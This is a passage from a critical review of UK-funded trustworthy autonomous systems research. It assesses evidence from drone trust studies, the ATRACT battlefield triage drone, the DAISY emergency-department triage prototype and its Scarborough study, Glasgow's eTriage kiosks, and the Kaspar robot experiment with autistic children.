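| Parnell and colleagues, pilots' trust | Interviews about real flights | Hub |
| Naiseh and colleagues, explanations | Questionnaire | Hub |
| Abioye and colleagues, picture quality | Simulation | Hub; separate EPSRC grant |
| Abioye and colleagues, delivery forecast | Simulation | Hub; the same separate EPSRC grant; Amazon |
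| Abioye and colleagues, brain signals | Proposed method | Trustworthy Autonomous Systems; the same separate EPSRC grant |
| Hunt and colleagues, swarm size | Simulation | Hub; another UKRI grant for the lead author |

The separate EPSRC grant was for research on drones that communicate through mobile phone networks.

Nobody in the three simulation experiments controlled a real drone. The only evidence from real flights comes from the six pilots' recollections of operating drones individually. Abioye and colleagues acknowledged that their simulation left out battery use and weather. Most participants were also new to drones, and in the experiment on picture quality, only seven of the 120 had operated one.

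Simulators also leave out what it is like to have drones flying nearby. Drones may have to come close enough to a person to pick up speech or gestures, and *Mapping Safe Zones for Co-located Human-UAV Interaction* (2024) is about how close they can fly without disrupting people or making them anxious.

### ATRACT and battlefield casualties

ATRACT (A Trustworthy Robotic Autonomous system to support Casualty Triage) was a project to develop a drone that helps military medics sort patients by urgency. Its name resembles the hub's, but EPSRC funded it. The award was £869,031, which the University of Portsmouth (2023) reported as "over £850,000". Edge Hill University led the work with Loughborough, Brighton and Portsmouth. The project ran from 18 April 2023 to 18 April 2026, and the university lists it as finished.

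The team wanted to help medics who cannot easily move between several wounded soldiers. They pointed to Ukraine, where cheap, accurate shoulder-launched missiles have made it more dangerous to evacuate casualties by helicopter. The drone would search difficult terrain for injured soldiers, then use several kinds of sensor to monitor their vital signs and the severity of their injuries. It would use this data to predict who needed treatment first, and update the prediction as the soldiers' condition changed. It would also send information to any medics on their way, who could then prioritise casualties before landing and spend less time on the ground. The researchers concentrated on the first ten minutes after injury and planned to test the system in the field.

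In the project's paper *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, Lee, Ahmad and colleagues consider how to build ethical principles into a military system meant to save lives. The accompanying *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, starts from the premise that an AI system can comply with the law and still be unethical or unacceptable to society. This matters for triage because a wrong prediction could send the medic to the wrong soldier first.

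An ethics framework cannot show how often the drone would make that mistake, or whether medics would make better decisions with the drone. Edge Hill's description of the finished project includes no field test results.

### Ships, industrial robots and defence partners

In 2020 the hub planned maritime work, but little published research on ships followed. Maritime professionals attended the workshop on rescue missions and could include boats or underwater robots, but the final scenario used drones and ground vehicles. Some of the pilots Parnell and colleagues interviewed had experience with surface or underwater vehicles, although the interviews were about flying.

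The parcel-delivery experiment came closest to an industrial use, but it was entirely simulated. Researchers at the University of Bristol have worked on robot swarms for logistics and similar tasks. Bristol also led the functionality node, so its link to the programme does not show that the hub paid for its swarms.

Among the defence partners, the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory made the clearest contribution. One of its researchers, Alec Banks, co-wrote the proposal to measure workload from brain signals. Two others, Ben Grindley and Katie Phillips, worked with colleagues at Southampton to study when pilots of highly automated drones should intervene. They interviewed nine pilots using a version of Parnell's method that includes trust.

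Thales and BAE Systems were partners of the hub, but neither appears in the funding statements for the swarm research. Clark and colleagues did not identify the employers of the defence professionals at the workshop, so staff from the two companies may have been among them.

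## Hospital triage and assistive robots

In the hub's research on cars and drones, the person who relied on a system usually also supervised it. In hospitals and schools, different people often have these two roles. For example, a patient answers a triage system's questions, while a doctor decides how much weight to give its report. A child plays with a robot that a researcher or teacher controls.

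DAISY (Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted Triage) is a prototype for helping emergency departments triage patients, or sort them by urgency, when they arrive. It questions patients, helps them take their own measurements and suggests to the clinician what may be wrong. The University of York developed it with York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals, and the hub supported it as a pump-priming project. *Autonomous Emergency Triage Support System*, by Ashaolu, Lyons and colleagues, also acknowledges funding from the resilience node and the Assuring Autonomy International Programme.

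### A patient's path through DAISY

Normally, a patient who walks into an emergency department describes the problem to a receptionist, who can alert staff if the case looks severe. A triage clinician then asks more detailed questions, measures vital signs such as temperature and pulse, and decides how urgent the case is. Later, another clinician examines the patient and decides on treatment. DAISY collects the answers and measurements before the patient has seen any clinician:

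1. On arrival, the patient chooses between ordinary triage and DAISY.
2. Patients who choose DAISY go to a bay with medical devices, where a robot or tablet guides them through questions on a touchscreen.
3. They measure their own blood pressure, temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood oxygen.
4. An algorithm named dAvInci compares the data with a set of rules and produces a report. The report lists the symptoms and measurements, possible conditions, and suggested tests, referrals and simple treatments such as painkillers.
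5. The patient returns to the waiting room, and a clinician confirms, adds to or removes the suggestions.

Unlike the ATRACT battlefield drone, DAISY is not intended for people who need immediate life-saving treatment.

### Why the team wrote rules

DAISY uses rules that draw on NHS guidelines and an emergency consultant's experience, whereas many medical AI systems learn patterns from patient records. The University of York's *DAISY* explains that the team wanted clinicians to see how the system reached its suggestions, and those suggestions to match a human clinician's decisions. Clinicians can also add or edit rules. This partly addresses the problem described in the hub's "Mind the Gap" work on healthcare.

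Learning from records would also have been difficult. According to the University of York's *Outcomes*, a summary of the project's findings, hospital data contained omissions and errors. The records also gave the final diagnosis, made after further tests, instead of the first assessment that DAISY would have to reproduce.

Each rule combines four kinds of data, and DAISY lists a condition only if the patient meets the rule on all four. Ashaolu and colleagues published the rule for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The table applies this rule to two invented patients.

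| Kind of data | Meningitis rule | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic: age, sex and similar facts | Anyone | Woman aged 24 | Woman aged 24 |
| Anatomical: where the problem is | Head or neck | Head | Head |
| Subjective: symptoms the patient reports | Rash, or sensitivity to light, or headache with vomiting | Headache with vomiting | Headache with vomiting |
| Objective: measurements | At least two of: temperature below 36.0°C or above 37.9°C; pulse above 90; breathing rate above 20 | 38.4°C, pulse 96, breathing rate 18 | 38.4°C, pulse 90, breathing rate 18 |
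| Result | | DAISY lists meningitis | DAISY does not list meningitis |

The second patient's pulse is exactly 90 and the rule requires more than 90, so her temperature is her only abnormal sign. A pulse of 91 would change the result. DAISY would not have suggested meningitis, but the clinician would still see her headache, vomiting and fever in the report and could suspect it.

Fixed thresholds also depend on accurate measurements. The York team found that patients made mistakes even with simple devices, such as using blood pressure monitors incorrectly, and that hair could get in the way of a forehead thermometer. If hair lowered the first patient's reading from 38.4°C to 37.8°C, she would not meet the rule either, despite her fast pulse.

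### Tests on invented patients and volunteers

Ashaolu and colleagues first tested DAISY on 6,237 synthetic (fictional) patients, and the system produced a report for each one. The team's medical expert checked the reports by hand and judged 16,995 of 20,790 assessments correct, or about 82%.

The 82% figure is the share of assessments that were correct, not the share of patients whose reports were fully correct. Each assessment is one suggested condition, and the average patient received more than three. If each of the 3,795 wrong assessments had belonged to a different patient, only 39% of patients would have had a report without a mistake.

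The team's own clinical expert both made the test data and checked the answers. The test therefore shows how closely the software matched that expert's judgement, but not whether other doctors would agree or whether the suggestions would be right for real patients.

The 6,237 synthetic patients were probably variations on just nine basic cases. The published percentages fit nine cases, each repeated at 63 ages and 11 temperatures, which gives exactly that number of records. Every patient had blood oxygen above 95% and none had low blood pressure, so the test left out two important warning signs of serious illness.

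Ashaolu and colleagues attributed the errors to missing rules and to a ranking system that poorly handled multiple names for the same or similar illnesses. They did not report missed conditions and false alarms separately. The distinction matters in triage because a missed case of meningitis could be fatal, whereas a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary test.

Twelve people with a computing background also tried the prototype and rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, they rated ease of use at 4 for the software and 3.33 for the medical equipment. They tended to disagree that they would need technical help with the software (2), but leaned towards agreeing that they would need it with the equipment (3.42). Their ratings for trust (3.42) and reliability (3) were close to neutral. People who arrive at an emergency department may be in pain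 or unused to computers, so they would probably need more help than these volunteers.

### What clinicians expected

Townsend, Plant and colleagues (2023), in *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in emergency triage*, interviewed nine NHS practitioners with one month to 22 years of experience in emergency medicine. Most supported the idea of DAISY. They thought it could take a basic history, prompt staff to order tests earlier and identify very ill patients in the waiting room. One suggested that, with enough robots, it might halve the triage nurse's workload. Some also thought patients might tell a machine about domestic abuse or an embarrassing injury more readily than they would tell a person.

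Several practitioners worried that DAISY, which would have only measurements and the patient's answers, would miss signs of serious illness. They said they could sometimes tell that a patient was seriously ill from their colour, body language or unusual quietness, even when the measurements were normal. A York doctoral student later received EPSRC funding to extend the prototype to take account of signs such as a cough or the patient's complexion.

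The practitioners also wanted evidence before they relied on the system. Some asked for trial data, and one expected to double-check everything DAISY did at first. This caution is appropriate for an unproven system, but the checking would take up some of the time DAISY is meant to save.

Townsend and colleagues also used a language model to score the emotional tone of the interviews from −1 to +1. Passages about DAISY averaged 0.55, compared with 0.24 for the interviews overall. The scores are weak evidence that clinicians would accept the system, because the practitioners were comparing their daily work with a prototype they had to imagine.

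### The Scarborough hospital study

In 2025 the team took DAISY into the emergency department at Scarborough Hospital for a feasibility study, which examines whether people can use and will accept a system, not whether it improves their health. York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals' *Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY, the robot-assisted triage system* (2025) says a charitable legacy from Elsie May Sykes made the study possible. The trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024), also lists EPSRC as a funder, with a grant code that appears to belong to the hub's pump-priming project. The hub supported the prototype, but charity money paid for at least part of the hospital study.

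Adults who came to the department by themselves could volunteer before or after seeing the triage nurse. They used DAISY in a private cubicle for up to 30 minutes, with help from a relative or carer if they needed it. A researcher watched and intervened only if the patient asked. The patient then answered five questions about the experience and returned to their place in the queue. Doctors based treatment only on their own diagnosis.

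The team planned to recruit 100 patients in five months. Recruitment started in February 2025 and, after several extensions, ended on 31 March 2026 with 156 people enrolled. This shows that the hospital could find willing patients, but judging how acceptable DAISY is also requires knowing how many refused.

The study had two restrictions that protected patients from an unproven system. Taking part did not change anyone's place in the queue, so the study could not show whether DAISY shortens waits. The researchers also excluded people with reduced consciousness, people who needed urgent transfer to the resuscitation area and anyone they considered too unwell, so the study could not show how well DAISY recognises the most urgent cases.

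The study's main objective was to find out whether patients accepted DAISY, but its primary outcome was whether DAISY generated a report. A patient could complete the process and still dislike it, so the questionnaires are a better measure of acceptance. The researchers also planned to compare DAISY's reports with the clinicians' recorded opinions. This comparison would provide the first evidence of how well the rules work on real patients, although only those well enough to take part.

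An earlier version of the ISRCTN entry gave 30 June 2026 as the intended publication date. The April 2026 version lists the study as completed but contains no results, and the team does not appear to have published any since.

### Glasgow's triage kiosks

A simpler system, eConsult's eTriage, entered routine use in Scotland while DAISY was still a research prototype. Digital Health's *NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde rolls out digital triage system* (2026) reports that the health board started using eTriage touchscreen kiosks at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital on 24 June 2026 and at the Royal Alexandra Hospital on 30 June. Glasgow Royal Infirmary and Inverclyde Royal Hospital were due to follow in July. NHS Lanarkshire had introduced the system in spring 2025.

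Patients check in at a kiosk and answer a few questions about their symptoms. Staff receive the answers immediately and use them alongside ordinary triage to decide who needs urgent attention. NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde says in *NHSGGC introduces digital triage in A&Es to support faster, safer patient care* that the system also lets staff monitor the waiting room in real time.

DAISY and eTriage both collect a patient's history early, but DAISY also collects vital signs and suggests conditions, tests and treatments. The board describes eTriage only as a way to give staff information sooner. Patients using a kiosk therefore can't misuse a thermometer or blood pressure cuff, but staff still have to take the measurements.

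NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde's questions and answers for patients in *Accident & Emergency* address several concerns that clinicians raised about DAISY. Staff remain responsible for every decision, a nurse or doctor still assesses each patient, and anyone can check in at reception instead. The kiosks work only in English, so patients who need another language must ask staff for help. Some of the clinicians Townsend and colleagues interviewed had hoped that a machine would reduce language barriers, but DAISY also used only English at Scarborough.

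The board expects the kiosks to reduce queues at check-in and help staff find urgent cases sooner, but its announcement includes no measurements of either. The board may later use patients' answers to direct some of them to a virtual consultation or another service. Mistakes would then be more serious, because a patient who described their symptoms badly might leave the emergency department, where staff could have noticed them getting worse.

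### Kaspar Explains

Kaspar is a child-sized robot, about 56 centimetres tall, that the University of Hertfordshire designed to help autistic children practise social skills. Its face is simpler and more predictable than a person's. In the Kaspar Explains project, the university worked with King's College London, the Canadian company Compusult and Garston Manor, a specialist school in Hertfordshire (University Alliance, *Hertfordshire helping children with autism understand the world with Kaspar*, 2021).

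The researchers wanted to help children with visual perspective taking, which means understanding that another person may see something different. For example, a child may not realise that they are holding a picture too low for the robot Kaspar to see. They tested whether children would learn faster if Kaspar told them why it could not see.

Sarda Gou, Lakatos and colleagues, in *Kaspar Explains*, report an experiment with ten autistic children aged seven to ten, nine boys and one girl. The hub and the verifiability node funded it. Each child played four games in which Kaspar asked to see particular animals:

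- The child found a picture in the room and held it in front of Kaspar's eyes.
- The child turned a cube with a different animal on each side until Kaspar faced the right one.
- The child moved Kaspar's head towards a picture.
- The child turned a divided table to show Kaspar an animal, or said which animal Kaspar could see.

When a child made a mistake, Kaspar could give one of 16 explanations, such as that the picture was too close to the robot's eyes. A causal model, a set of equations linking possible causes to their effects, determined which explanation applied. The model included the picture's distance, position and rotation, and anything blocking the view.

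However, researchers controlled Kaspar from a keyboard, so the robot did not observe and explain the mistakes by itself. In *Kaspar Causally Explains*, Araujo, Holthaus and colleagues describe how a human operator supplied the model's inputs. The experiment therefore tested whether the explanations helped children, not whether an autonomous robot could choose them reliably.

Each child had three sessions within two weeks. Sarda Gou and colleagues randomly divided the children into two groups. One group received explanations in the first and third sessions, and the other only in the second. This way, every child received some explanations, and the researchers could compare the groups in each session.

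Across all the sessions, 82% of the children's actions were correct with explanations (323 of 394), compared with 70% without them (238 of 338). The group with explanations did significantly better in the first session, by an estimated 13 to 43 percentage points, but not in the second or third. Sarda Gou and colleagues concluded that explanations helped children improve faster, although both groups eventually reached a similar level.

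That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The children did not take a test before the first session, so the group that started with explanations may already have been better at the games. With only ten children, random assignment could easily produce such a gap. The overall comparison also treated the 30 sessions as independent, although each child took part in three, so its p-value of 0.04 is less convincing.

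Praise could also have affected the result. Sarda Gou and colleagues say in one place that children in sessions without explanations received no feedback, and in another that Kaspar still praised their correct answers. If Kaspar praised children only in the sessions with explanations, the experiment cannot separate the effect of praise from that of explanations. Kaspar also kept explaining in the sessions with explanations until the child succeeded, so some of the extra correct actions may have been second attempts.

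The University of Hertfordshire's *Kaspar explains* states the project's original hypothesis that a robot able to explain itself would be a more trustworthy educational tool for children, parents and teachers. The experiment with children measured correct actions instead of trust. Twenty adults rated trustworthiness, among other qualities, after watching videos of Kaspar's explanations. Their ratings were above neutral, but all 20 were students or staff from research groups at the two universities.

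*Kaspar Explains* (Holthaus, Lakatos and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the project, again with 20 adults and ten children. It concludes that explanations can help children understand and retain what they learn about other people's views. The experiment's sessions all took place within two weeks, so they cannot show whether the improvement lasts or carries over to everyday life. The team plans to try causal explanations in other parts of the school curriculum.
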